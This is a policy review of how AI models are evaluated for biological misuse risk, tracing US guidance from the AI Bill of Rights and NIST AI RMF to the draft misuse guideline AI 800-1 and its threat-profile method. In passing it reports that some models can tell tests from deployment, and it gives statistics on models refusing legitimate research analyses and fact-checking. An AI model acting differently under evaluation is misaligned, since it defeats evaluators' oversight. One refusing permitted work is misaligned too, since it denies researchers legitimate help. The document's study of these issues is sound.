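# Biosecurity evaluation standards for AI models: from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to domain-specific benchmarks

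## What biosecurity evaluations of AI models try to find out

Biosecurity evaluations of AI models test whether a model could help someone deliberately cause harm with biology, and whether the safeguards against such use work. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups run them, often before a model's release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes measurement methods and voluntary standards, defines biosecurity as security measures against the loss, theft, misuse or intentional release of pathogens and toxins, and of related materials, information and technology. It defines biosafety as the practices and containment that protect people from unintentional exposure. Both definitions appear in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for AI developers that is mainly about deliberate harm.

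### Why a general-purpose model might matter

Biology is a dual-use field, meaning that the same ability can help produce a cure or a weapon. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND who previously built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security vulnerabilities, discusses this in a RAND podcast (2026). She explains that a model that reasons well about biological systems can support research, diagnostics and teaching, but in the wrong hands the same reasoning could support a harmful design.

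A chatbot might give such a person knowledge by explaining a scattered technical literature at whatever level they need, help with planning by putting the steps of a project in order, and help with troubleshooting. Libraries are least useful for troubleshooting, because a manual describes the procedure that works, while someone whose experiment has failed needs help working out what went wrong from the result. Until recently, that help had to come from a colleague or a supervisor. NIST counts missing hands-on know-how, gaps in expertise across disciplines and laboratory troubleshooting among the technical barriers that a model might lower, though a model cannot supply the laboratory itself.

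All of this concerns foundation models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. Biological AI models are trained on biological data, for instance to predict or design proteins or genomes, and they typically output a sequence or a structure rather than advice. Guerra sorts the risks into help for a person who wants a biological weapon, help in getting past biosecurity controls, and novelty, meaning designs that do not exist in nature. Language models most obviously raise concerns about help, while biological models most obviously raise concerns about novelty.

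Evaluators cannot mark a protein design like an exam answer, and NIST treats the specialised models separately because they usually need different measurement methods. The families overlap, however, because a language model can operate a protein design tool. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on refusal tests, lists a benchmark called ABLE that covers this combination.

### Capability, safeguards and risk

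People discussing test results often conflate capability, safeguards and risk. Capability is what a model can do when a competent person tries to get the best out of it. Safeguards affect what the model will do when somebody asks. Risk concerns how much harm results in the world.

Evaluators usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that they run in the same way on different models. Benchmark scores are easy to produce and compare, which is largely why people quote them as if they were answers to all three questions.

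Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering requests or limiting who has access. *BioTIER* explains that refusal tests measure whether a model responds to a request, not what it knows or can produce. A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly, or give a long answer that is wrong. Refusal rates can also be a poor guide to what a model produces when it does comply. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites SPIKE-Bench, a test of protein sequences written by language models, in which refusal behaviour poorly predicted the sequences' risk scores.

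NIST defines misuse risk as a combination of the probability that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm and the size of that harm. Much of this risk depends on factors outside the model. Causing harm often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with, and NIST adds that existing controls, such as those on physical materials, may matter substantially more. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra similarly describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway. Because the whole pathway is so hard to test, evaluators rely on what she calls "snapshots".

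A model that performs well on biology benchmarks may not help novices complete laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model a virology workflow. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models for their performance on biology benchmarks, and the models ran with their safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content) switched off. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone.

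The benchmark scores did not show how the same models would have answered with their filters on. They also did not show what a beginner would achieve with the answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that a reply is wrong.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't prove that the models were useless. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that needed only a computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the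 trial's numbers are a weak guide to current models. Even so, the mid-2025 models show that a model can score highly and still give novices bad advice.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance on a task when a model is available, compared with a control group. The trial needed its internet-only group as that control, because the success rate of participants with a model can't show by itself whether the model helped. On the main outcome, the success rate was 5.2% with a model and 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference of −1.4 percentage points is well within what chance would produce.

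Marginal risk is the corresponding idea for harm: the risk that a model adds beyond what the same people could do with other available means. In the simplest form, with *p* for the probability of harm and *h* for its size,

marginal risk = (*p* × *h* with the model) − (*p* × *h* without it).

An uplift study informs one part of this expression by estimating how the chance of success changes for one kind of person on one task. It does not estimate how many people would try, whether they could obtain what they need, or how bad the outcome would be. Marginal risk also differs from person to person. NIST notes that some actors are already likely to succeed by other routes, so a model changes little for them.

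Marginal risk depends on what "without the model" means. Many evaluations have no relevant human or other non-AI baseline, according to Keller, Steed and Bergman in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's guideline would have developers include existing AI models in the baseline, as tools people already have. That is reasonable for judging a single release, but ten successive models may each add little to the one before and together add a great deal to what a person could do with a search engine. A claim that marginal risk is small is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

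### Reasoning from a safer task

The most direct experiment would be to see whether people with a model can make a biological weapon, but nobody is allowed to run it. NIST warns that realistic imitation of malicious actors may be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical". Data on past chemical and biological attacks are too limited to give a firm baseline, even without accounting for AI. Unless an attack occurs, evaluators may never learn whether their predictions were right.

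Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe but need skills similar to those of a dangerous task. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a recent example from OpenAI's safety documentation for its GPT-6.2 models. An outside group asked the model, in simulation, to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and to design a way of checking the result. To draw a conclusion about misuse from this test, a reader has to assume that the result would also hold for a dangerous organism and in a real laboratory, and each assumption needs its own support. Other kinds of test resemble the misuse task more or less closely, but all of them require some assumptions of this kind.

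A model that fails at one step of a complex task will probably fail at the whole task, and NIST treats weak performance on such a subtask as a strong indication of that. Success at one step is usually weaker evidence, because the model may still fail at the others. Easy tests are therefore good for ruling out danger but poor for establishing it. They are also becoming less useful, because a test that every strong model passes cannot rule out danger from any of them, and NIST wrote in January 2025 that the best models often match human experts on tasks simpler than misuse.

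Whether a proxy supports the conclusion drawn from it depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users claim it measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy on a given set of mathematics problems, which an evaluator can observe directly, from a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which is abstract and needs indirect indicators. A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. A biology benchmark can support, almost by itself, the claim that a model answers written questions about laboratory work correctly. The claim that the model can rescue a failing experiment needs more evidence, and the claim that it would let a beginner succeed needs still more.

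A benchmark can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a model can solve some tests built on biological sequences by picking up simple statistical features, such as a sequence's length or the proportions of its components. A high score then reflects pattern-matching rather than biological understanding. The review proposes controlling for those features and checking whether performance collapses.

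Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. The design principles of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools), call for objective and reproducible scoring, preferably by a program that checks the files an agent has produced. Human and AI graders rely on judgement, which varies. But a reliable test can still be invalid. For example, a benchmark may return the same score on every run even though a model passes it by measuring the length of a sequence.

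### Missing a danger and reporting a false one

A false negative occurs when an evaluator concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability that it has. This can happen because the evaluator put less effort, time or money into getting good performance than a determined misuser would, or left out tools that people will later connect to the model. The model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions experimental evidence that some models can distinguish between the two.

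A false positive is a report of a dangerous capability that the model does not have. This typically happens, as NIST describes, when a cheap early benchmark suggests a danger that more rigorous and realistic testing does not confirm.

If an evaluation misses a dangerous capability (a false negative), the developer may release the model with safeguards too weak for what it can do. The worst outcome is a biological attack that the model made possible. NIST points out that once a developer has made a model's weights (the numbers that define it) widely available, the options for withdrawing it are severely limited.

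A false positive does less harm per case than a false negative, but the harm recurs every day. The developer delays a useful model or tightens its safeguards, and researchers doing ordinary work run into the restrictions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research, and found refusal rates between 7% and 74%. Those refusals need not stem from a mistaken evaluation, but they show how unnecessary caution would hinder legitimate research. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reports that he tried to have AI agents check the facts in his review of biosecurity testing, but nearly every model he used refused, so he went back to proofreading by hand.

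For chemistry and biology, NIST advises evaluators to minimize false negatives and to err on the side of caution when results conflict. If a false negative does harm *M* and a false positive does harm *F*, treating the capability as present minimizes expected harm whenever its probability exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a false negative is a hundred times as harmful, that threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and a rule that triggers at 1% may trigger for almost every capable model, so developers could no longer use it to decide which models need the stronger safeguards. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both. Because better evidence is expensive, NIST suggests starting with cheap tests and using more precise ones when the first results are worrying or unclear.

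## How general AI guidance was extended to biology and cybersecurity

NIST's misuse guideline, which advises erring on the side of caution in biology, is still a draft. It is one of a series of US government documents that began in 2022 with civil rights and did not address biological weapons until a year later. The series only partly follows a single progression from broad principles to a risk framework to biosecurity tests.

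The biggest change was in what evaluators had to test. This shifted from an automated system and its effect on the people it was used to judge, in 2022, to a model used by a particular kind of attacker, by 2025.

### Civil rights and general risk management

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper with no legal force. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives, meaning that people can opt out of an automated system where appropriate and deal with a person instead. The principles apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan.

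The Blueprint calls for testing a system before deployment, comparing its results across groups of people, and monitoring it in use. It also calls for evaluation by someone independent of the developer, with results made public where possible. The Blueprint assumes that the system makes or influences decisions about identifiable people. A chatbot that explains laboratory technique to a would-be attacker makes no such decisions, and the people at risk may never interact with it.

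In January 2023 NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which Congress had called for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary and covers any AI system in any organisation. NIST divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies, responsibilities and tolerance for risk. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it chooses metrics and tests the system. Under Manage, it decides what to do about the risks, including whether to proceed with the system.

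Evaluators mostly work under the framework's Measure function. They document their test sets, metrics and tools, involve assessors who did not build the system, and record how far the results hold beyond the test conditions. They also check whether the system meets NIST's criteria for trustworthy AI, which are that it be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST sets no pass marks and leaves the tolerable level of risk to each organisation, so two developers can both follow the framework and make opposite decisions on the same test result.

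Most of these traits describe a system that works well for the people who deploy it, so they are not well suited to assessing misuse. A model that answers virology questions more accurately is more valid and reliable, but also more useful to someone planning an attack. NIST's description of resilience mentions adversarial use, but the AI RMF has no procedure for identifying the adversary or determining what the model would add to their capabilities.

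### The executive order and its benchmark clause

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, brought biological weapons into the general guidance on AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a widely applicable model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. The leading example is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition also covers models that enable powerful cyberattacks or help a system evade human control.

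A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards that try to block dangerous uses. This was the most important part of the order for evaluators, because a model that refuses every dangerous request could still count as dual-use.

Section 4.1(a)(i)(C) links general AI guidance to biology benchmarks. It gave NIST 270 days to start an initiative on "guidance and benchmarks" for testing and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". It set no deadline for finishing a benchmark, and it did not specify what a biosecurity benchmark should measure or what score should cause concern.

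Neighbouring clauses required NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and guidelines for red-teaming dual-use foundation models. Evaluators now use the resulting documents. Red-teaming means having a team look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, often by adopting an attacker's methods. Section 4.1(b) required the Department of Energy to build tools to evaluate whether AI could generate outputs that represent nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. The tools also had to be able to assess near-term extrapolations of what AI systems could do.

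Most of this concerned voluntary guidance, but the order's reporting rules were mandatory. Under section 4.2, companies developing potential dual-use foundation models had to give the government the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST issued its guidance, their reports had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether the model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, but this rule did not require them to run such tests.

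The order's reporting rule provisionally covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Computation is easy to count before a model exists, which suits a reporting rule, but it is a poor substitute for a capability test. NIST later wrote that such quantities have an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities and its potential for misuse.

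The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also fitted biological models badly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), commenting on NIST's first draft guideline on misuse, pointed out that not all biological AI models meet it. A protein model may have too few parameters or too narrow a set of training data. Such a model could exceed the lower computing threshold and still fall outside the guidance that NIST went on to write.

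### The Generative AI Profile

On 26 July 2024, the day the 270-day deadline expired, NIST published the final version of the companion to the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). A profile applies the AI RMF to a particular technology or sector. This one describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens and lists about 200 suggested actions under the framework's four functions.

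One of the 12 risks is "CBRN information or capabilities", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The others include invented facts, loss of privacy and environmental damage. The CBRN entry covers language models, which could help people without scientific training make sense of scattered public knowledge, and biological design tools, which could help design new harmful agents. Based on the studies then available, NIST judged that language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did. It added that producing a weapon would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure.

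The profile recommends that evaluators monitor how well AI tools could support weapons planning and what relevant data and tools the systems can access. This is enough for an organisation to list biology as a risk, but not to design a test. NIST's reassuring judgement is also dated, because it drew on studies of models from 2023 and early 2024, and the profile contains no rule for when newer results should replace it.

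### The misuse guideline and its seven objectives

NIST released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in the same month. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, wrote it as general advice on misuse. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments. The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute added separate appendices on cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and ways of measuring misuse risk. It also put more weight on marginal risk, adapted the guidelines for developers who release their weights openly, and added advice for others in the supply chain, such as cloud providers.

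For each of the guideline's seven objectives, NIST gives practices that would help meet it, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of documents that would show whether a developer had done so. The draft's diagram maps the objectives to stages of a model's life rather than to the AI RMF's functions, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Objective in AI 800-1 | Main work | Closest AI RMF function |
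|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast the model's abilities before training, list who might misuse them and how, estimate likelihood and impact | Map |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match expected abilities to safeguards, and plan the resources and decisions | Govern and Manage |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access | Estimate the risk of theft and secure the model accordingly | Manage |
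| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test the model's abilities and have red teams attack its safeguards | Measure |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Add safeguards, assess the remaining risk, then release, restrict or delay | Manage |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch for misuse, handle incidents, take reports from outsiders | Manage, with some Measure |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Publish methods and results, share information, report incidents | Govern |

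Objectives 1 and 4 of AI 800-1 correspond closely to the AI RMF, and the others more loosely. The two documents differ most clearly on theft. The AI RMF lists security as one trait among several, while AI 800-1 gives it a separate objective, because every safeguard that depends on controlling access fails once someone has stolen the weights. NIST therefore advises developers not to build a model that relies on confidentiality until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

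Objective 4 covers most of the evaluator's work, and NIST's AI 800-1 is much more specific here than the AI RMF. It recommends that evaluators list the tasks used to test each threat profile, which is a description of who might misuse the model, for what and how. They should describe each test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. They should also explain how the tasks relate to the misuse in question and where that reasoning is uncertain. This explanation gives readers the assumptions behind a proxy task, which a benchmark score alone doesn't reveal.

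The objectives in AI 800-1 are ordered so that a developer forecasts a model's abilities and chooses safeguards before seeing test results. The evaluator then checks the forecast and triggers a response that has already been planned. Without such a plan, a developer with a finished model and a worrying score has a strong commercial incentive to reinterpret the score. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk the model may pose in use, with a wider margin where the harm is severe or the estimate is uncertain.

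NIST AI 800-1 offers guidance rather than a standard that a model could pass or fail. NIST describes the practices as examples, lets developers meet the objectives however they consider appropriate, and acknowledges that the science may not yet allow some objectives to be fully met. It requires no particular test and sets no score at which a developer should stop. Two developers could therefore do very different amounts of testing and both truthfully claim to follow the guidance, and outsiders could judge how thorough each had been only from its documentation.

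### How much of the biology guidance came from each source

In the scope section of AI 800-1, NIST states that the guideline does not cover every important risk of foundation models and refers readers to the Blueprint, the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile for further guidance on the others. NIST does not present the Blueprint or the AI RMF there as a basis for AI 800-1.

Some of the Blueprint's advice reappears. Both documents recommend testing before deployment, outside evaluation and monitoring afterwards, and the Blueprint also recommends protection against unintended but foreseeable uses. But engineers and regulators had asked for the same measures for medicines and aircraft for decades, so the overlap is weak evidence that one document came from the other. The Blueprint's distinctive content, such as protection from discrimination and the right to reach a human being, has no counterpart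 in the biology appendix.

NIST's guidance draws on the AI RMF mostly for its framework. NIST uses the AI RMF's definition of risk as probability combined with magnitude, recommends the AI RMF as a resource for organising the work, and again leaves the organisation to decide what level of risk is tolerable.

The biology appendix differs from the AI RMF in where it expects developers to get their information. The AI RMF has an organisation map its own context, on the assumption that it can find out what it needs to know. In biology, NIST expects developers to understand their models but to depend on government agencies for information about threat actors, past incidents and emerging scenarios, some of it sensitive. A developer without contacts in those agencies cannot complete Objective 1 properly, however good its tests are.

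The other departure is in how much developers are encouraged to publish. The AI RMF lists transparency as a trait of trustworthy AI, and the Blueprint favours public reporting. For biology, NIST advises developers to publish their general framework, broad categories of actors and how they choose experts, but to consider carefully before sharing detailed scenarios, risk estimates or newly discovered routes to harm. Outsiders can then check whether an evaluation followed a sensible procedure, but they often can't check whether its conclusion was right.

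Much of the biology-specific guidance comes from the oversight of dual-use research. Under a May 2024 US policy, scientists and their institutions identify such research, review it and plan how to reduce its risks. NIST advises developers to build on such frameworks when they describe how a model might contribute to harm. It cites the 2024 policy for the expertise an assessment should draw on, and planning scenarios the Department of Homeland Security already used for threat scenarios. However, a committee reviewing an experiment knows the scientist, the laboratory and the protocol, while a model evaluator has to imagine the user, which is why AI 800-1 needs threat profiles.

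The test methods come largely from AI companies and researchers in the field. NIST cites a study by OpenAI and one by RAND as examples of testing whether people plan an attack better with a model. For question benchmarks, it refers to tests built elsewhere, including LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research questions. Its notes also cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company ties stronger safeguards to set levels of capability, much as a developer would under Objective 2.

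Borrowing from companies was sensible in 2024, when they had done much of the practical testing. But a guideline built from developers' own methods is likely to miss what those methods miss, and developers can then cite it to support what they were already doing. NIST partly guards against this by asking for independent red teams, and it cites in its notes a blog post that calls OpenAI's tests for these weapons unclear.

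The executive order defined the models in scope and gave NIST part of its mandate. In AI 800-1, NIST cites the order's red-teaming instruction in section 4.1(a)(ii) and a national security memorandum of October 2024 as its authority, but not the benchmark clause. The second draft has appendices on both fields named in that clause, cybersecurity and biology, and adds chemistry to the latter. It gives guidance on evaluation but contains no biosecurity benchmark.

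The biology appendix takes its definition of risk and its way of organising the work from the AI RMF. Most of its advice on what to look for and how to test for it comes from dual-use research policy and the early company tests. The Blueprint probably had little influence on the appendix.

### What followed the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft of AI 800-1 appeared. The revocation ended the order's reporting rules and its instruction to create benchmarks, but it did not withdraw what NIST had already published. NIST had developed the AI RMF under the 2020 Act, which it also cited in AI 800-1. NIST kept the consultation on the second draft open until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the close of that consultation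 as the latest step.

The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. This would affect the parts of the framework closest to the Blueprint but hardly change the parts that misuse evaluators rely on. Biosecurity remains a government concern under the plan, which calls for federal evaluation of advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones, and for better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

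The institute that wrote AI 800-1 has since changed its name twice. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Its mission has also changed. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The page also says that the centre will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", so the two fields named in the 2023 clause still appear together.

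Access to models now depends on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, support testing in classified settings, and allow specialists from other agencies to take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

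With the safeguards off, evaluators can measure capability directly, as the definition in the revoked order implied they should. The stated scope of the agreements is national security in general, so it isn't clear from the agreements alone how much of the testing concerns biology. Classified testing also lets evaluators use threat information that companies lack, but independent researchers can't check the methods or compare the results with their own.

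Cybersecurity has since taken priority over biology in presidential policy. The 2023 order's benchmark clause named both cybersecurity and biosecurity. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, creates a process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The results will help determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and NIST is among the agencies that must be consulted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security, focused mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

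NIST continues to work on biology on a smaller scale. In 2026 it renamed the consortium of outside organisations that advises on AI measurement and gave the consortium six task groups. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains that one of these groups will share insights on new ways to measure and evaluate AI in relation to chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's earlier meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it may be hard to tell what the group achieves.

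NIST's other evaluation work in 2026 is again general rather than domain-specific. AI 800-2, a draft, covers automated benchmarks for language models, and AI 800-3 covers the statistical analysis of their results. In August NIST published a draft of AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the AI RMF calls for. NIST is also launching a programme that gives researchers a sequestered testbed. Developers can't access the test material, so a model is less likely to score well simply because it was trained on the answers.

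In mid-November 2026, NIST's list of AI news showed no final version of AI 800-1 or AI 800-2 and no revised AI RMF. NIST's retitled AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the AI RMF, along with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Evaluators who want NIST's advice on biology therefore have to rely on a January 2025 draft, which predates the models that now need testing.

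| Document | Published | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | October 2022 | Final white paper, never binding |
| AI RMF 1.0 (NIST AI 100-1) | January 2023 | Final and voluntary; revision ordered in July 2025, none published |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | July 2024 | Final and voluntary |
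| Managing Misuse Risk (NIST AI 800-1) | July 2024; second version January 2025 | Second public draft; comments closed in March 2025 |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Current policy |
| Automated benchmarks (NIST AI 800-2) | 2026 | Draft |
| Statistics of evaluation (NIST AI 800-3) | 2026 | Published report |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2026 | In force; benchmarks for cyber capabilities |
| TEVV-Athlon (NIST AI 200-2) | August 2026 | First public draft; comments closed in October 2026 |

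## Deciding which actors, harms and models to test

Under NIST's January 2025 draft, developers start choosing what to test before they train a model. They first forecast its abilities using evidence from existing models of similar ability, which NIST calls proxy models. Widely used models are the best source because people have already studied them and some people may have misused them. Developers then write threat profiles, each of which identifies an actor, the chain of tasks the actor would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow.

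NIST considers detailed biological threat profiles necessary mainly for models that might extend what malicious actors can already do. For other models, a comparison with a proxy model is usually enough. This spares smaller developers a lot of work, but it depends on an accurate forecast of the model's capabilities. If the forecast is too low, the developer may rely on the comparison and never run the tests that would have exposed the mistake. NIST recommends measuring capabilities more often during development when the forecast is uncertain.

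### Actors and scenarios

NIST separates states, which often have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from non-state actors, which usually lack some of these. It offers three illustrative profiles of non-state actors:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities;
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant field;
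- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

Evaluators can compare these actors by scientific experience, available time, ability to obtain materials, and skill in using AI models. The choice of actor changes the test because people with different expertise need different help. Someone with a doctorate gains little from a clear explanation of basic technique, but might gain a lot from advice on a neighbouring field. A beginner may need the basic explanation and still be unable to act on it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues recruited people with minimal laboratory experience, so its results provide evidence about the lone actor with limited expertise but little about the trained scientist.

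*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to new actors, partly because of AI and cheaper DNA synthesis. A developer that wrote its profiles two years ago may therefore have underestimated what a small group can do.

The developer also needs to pair each actor with a scenario. NIST's high-level examples are releasing a known agent that spreads between people, using a known chemical or non-transmissible biological agent in a crowded place, and developing an enhanced or entirely new agent. Three non-state profiles and three scenarios give nine combinations, more than any developer can test thoroughly, even before the developer considers states or divides the scenarios further.

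### The barriers a model might lower

To find out where a model could make a difference, NIST has evaluators consider the technical, operational and motivational barriers that currently stop each actor. Technical barriers are scientific and practical problems, such as missing know-how or an experiment that fails for no obvious reason. Operational barriers concern facilities, equipment, money, staff and the checks that suppliers make on customers. Motivational barriers include the belief that a biological weapon is too difficult to make, fear of being identified, and moral or political norms against such weapons.

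Evaluators can test technical barriers most easily, because a question about a failed experiment has a right answer. Operational barriers are harder to test this way, and motivational barriers hardly show up in accuracy scores. A confident but mistaken answer would score zero on a benchmark, yet it might still convince someone that the project was manageable and needed no collaborators. NIST suggests that studies with human participants could also record changes in confidence and motivation.

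Evaluators also have to consider the barriers together because, as NIST notes, an actor who overcomes the technical barriers but not the operational ones may still do only limited harm. A high score on technical questions is therefore stronger evidence of risk from the organised group, which may have access to a facility, than from the lone actor, who probably does not.

Steph Guerra uses the same three kinds of barrier in the October 2026 RAND podcast. This shows that the scheme is still in use, but it isn't independent support, because she previously built up model evaluation at NIST.

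### Ranking the scenarios

NIST suggests that developers first pick a representative set of scenarios with different scales of harm, and then rank them by three factors:

- **Severity** is the size and scope of the harm if the actor succeeds. It covers illness and death, but also damage to animals, plants, the economy and national security.
- **Counterfactual effect** is the marginal risk that the model adds for that actor.
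- **Likelihood of lowering a barrier** is the chance that the model will have the necessary abilities within the period the assessment covers.

The most capable actors, such as states with professional laboratories, often rank lower because of the counterfactual effect. Scenarios in which the main obstacle is knowledge rank higher on the third factor, because a model is more likely to help with a laboratory protocol than with buying specialised equipment.

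NIST does not say how to combine the factors, and the method can change the ranking. Suppose a developer scores each factor from 1 to 5. A pandemic caused by a well-equipped state programme gets 5 for severity, 1 for counterfactual effect and 4 for likelihood. A smaller attack by an untrained person gets 3 for each. Adding the scores puts the state programme first, by 10 to 9, but multiplying them puts the untrained person first, by 27 to 20. Multiplying makes more sense if a scenario should drop out of the ranking when the model adds nothing for the actor, however severe the harm. An outsider can't interpret the ranking without knowing which method the developer used.

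Because there is little data on past attacks, most of these scores come from expert judgement. NIST recommends consulting experts in both the relevant sciences and security, and mentions the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. NIST also asks developers to record where the experts disagreed. This is useful because an average score of 3 may come from half the experts saying 1 and half saying 5.

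### From a category of task to a measurable question

A scenario is still too broad to test. Table D.4 of the NIST draft breaks the relevant abilities into seven kinds of task and gives each a use profile, which describes its balance of legitimate and harmful uses. "Mixed dual-use" tasks have many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. "High-impact dual-use" tasks have significant legitimate uses but could also cause serious harm. "Predominantly harmful" tasks have very few legitimate uses.

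| Kind of task | Use profile | Legitimate value |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating scientific knowledge | Mixed dual-use | More efficient research and faster discovery |
| Laboratory assistance | High-impact dual-use | More accurate experiments with fewer human errors |
| Laboratory automation | High-impact dual-use | Faster and cheaper research |
| Acquiring or synthesising agents | High-impact dual-use | Material for research and countermeasures |
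| Designing agents and testing them by computer | High-impact dual-use | Understanding agents and developing countermeasures |
| Weaponization and dissemination | Predominantly harmful | Very limited |
| Circumventing biosecurity controls | Predominantly harmful | None, except in authorised testing |

The use profiles are more helpful for choosing safeguards than for choosing tests. A developer can block help with weaponization without much hindering legitimate researchers, however skilled the model is. Four of the seven kinds of task fall in the middle group, where blocking everything would obstruct much useful work. Precise measurement matters most for these tasks, because the developer needs to know how much risk it would accept by leaving the ability available.

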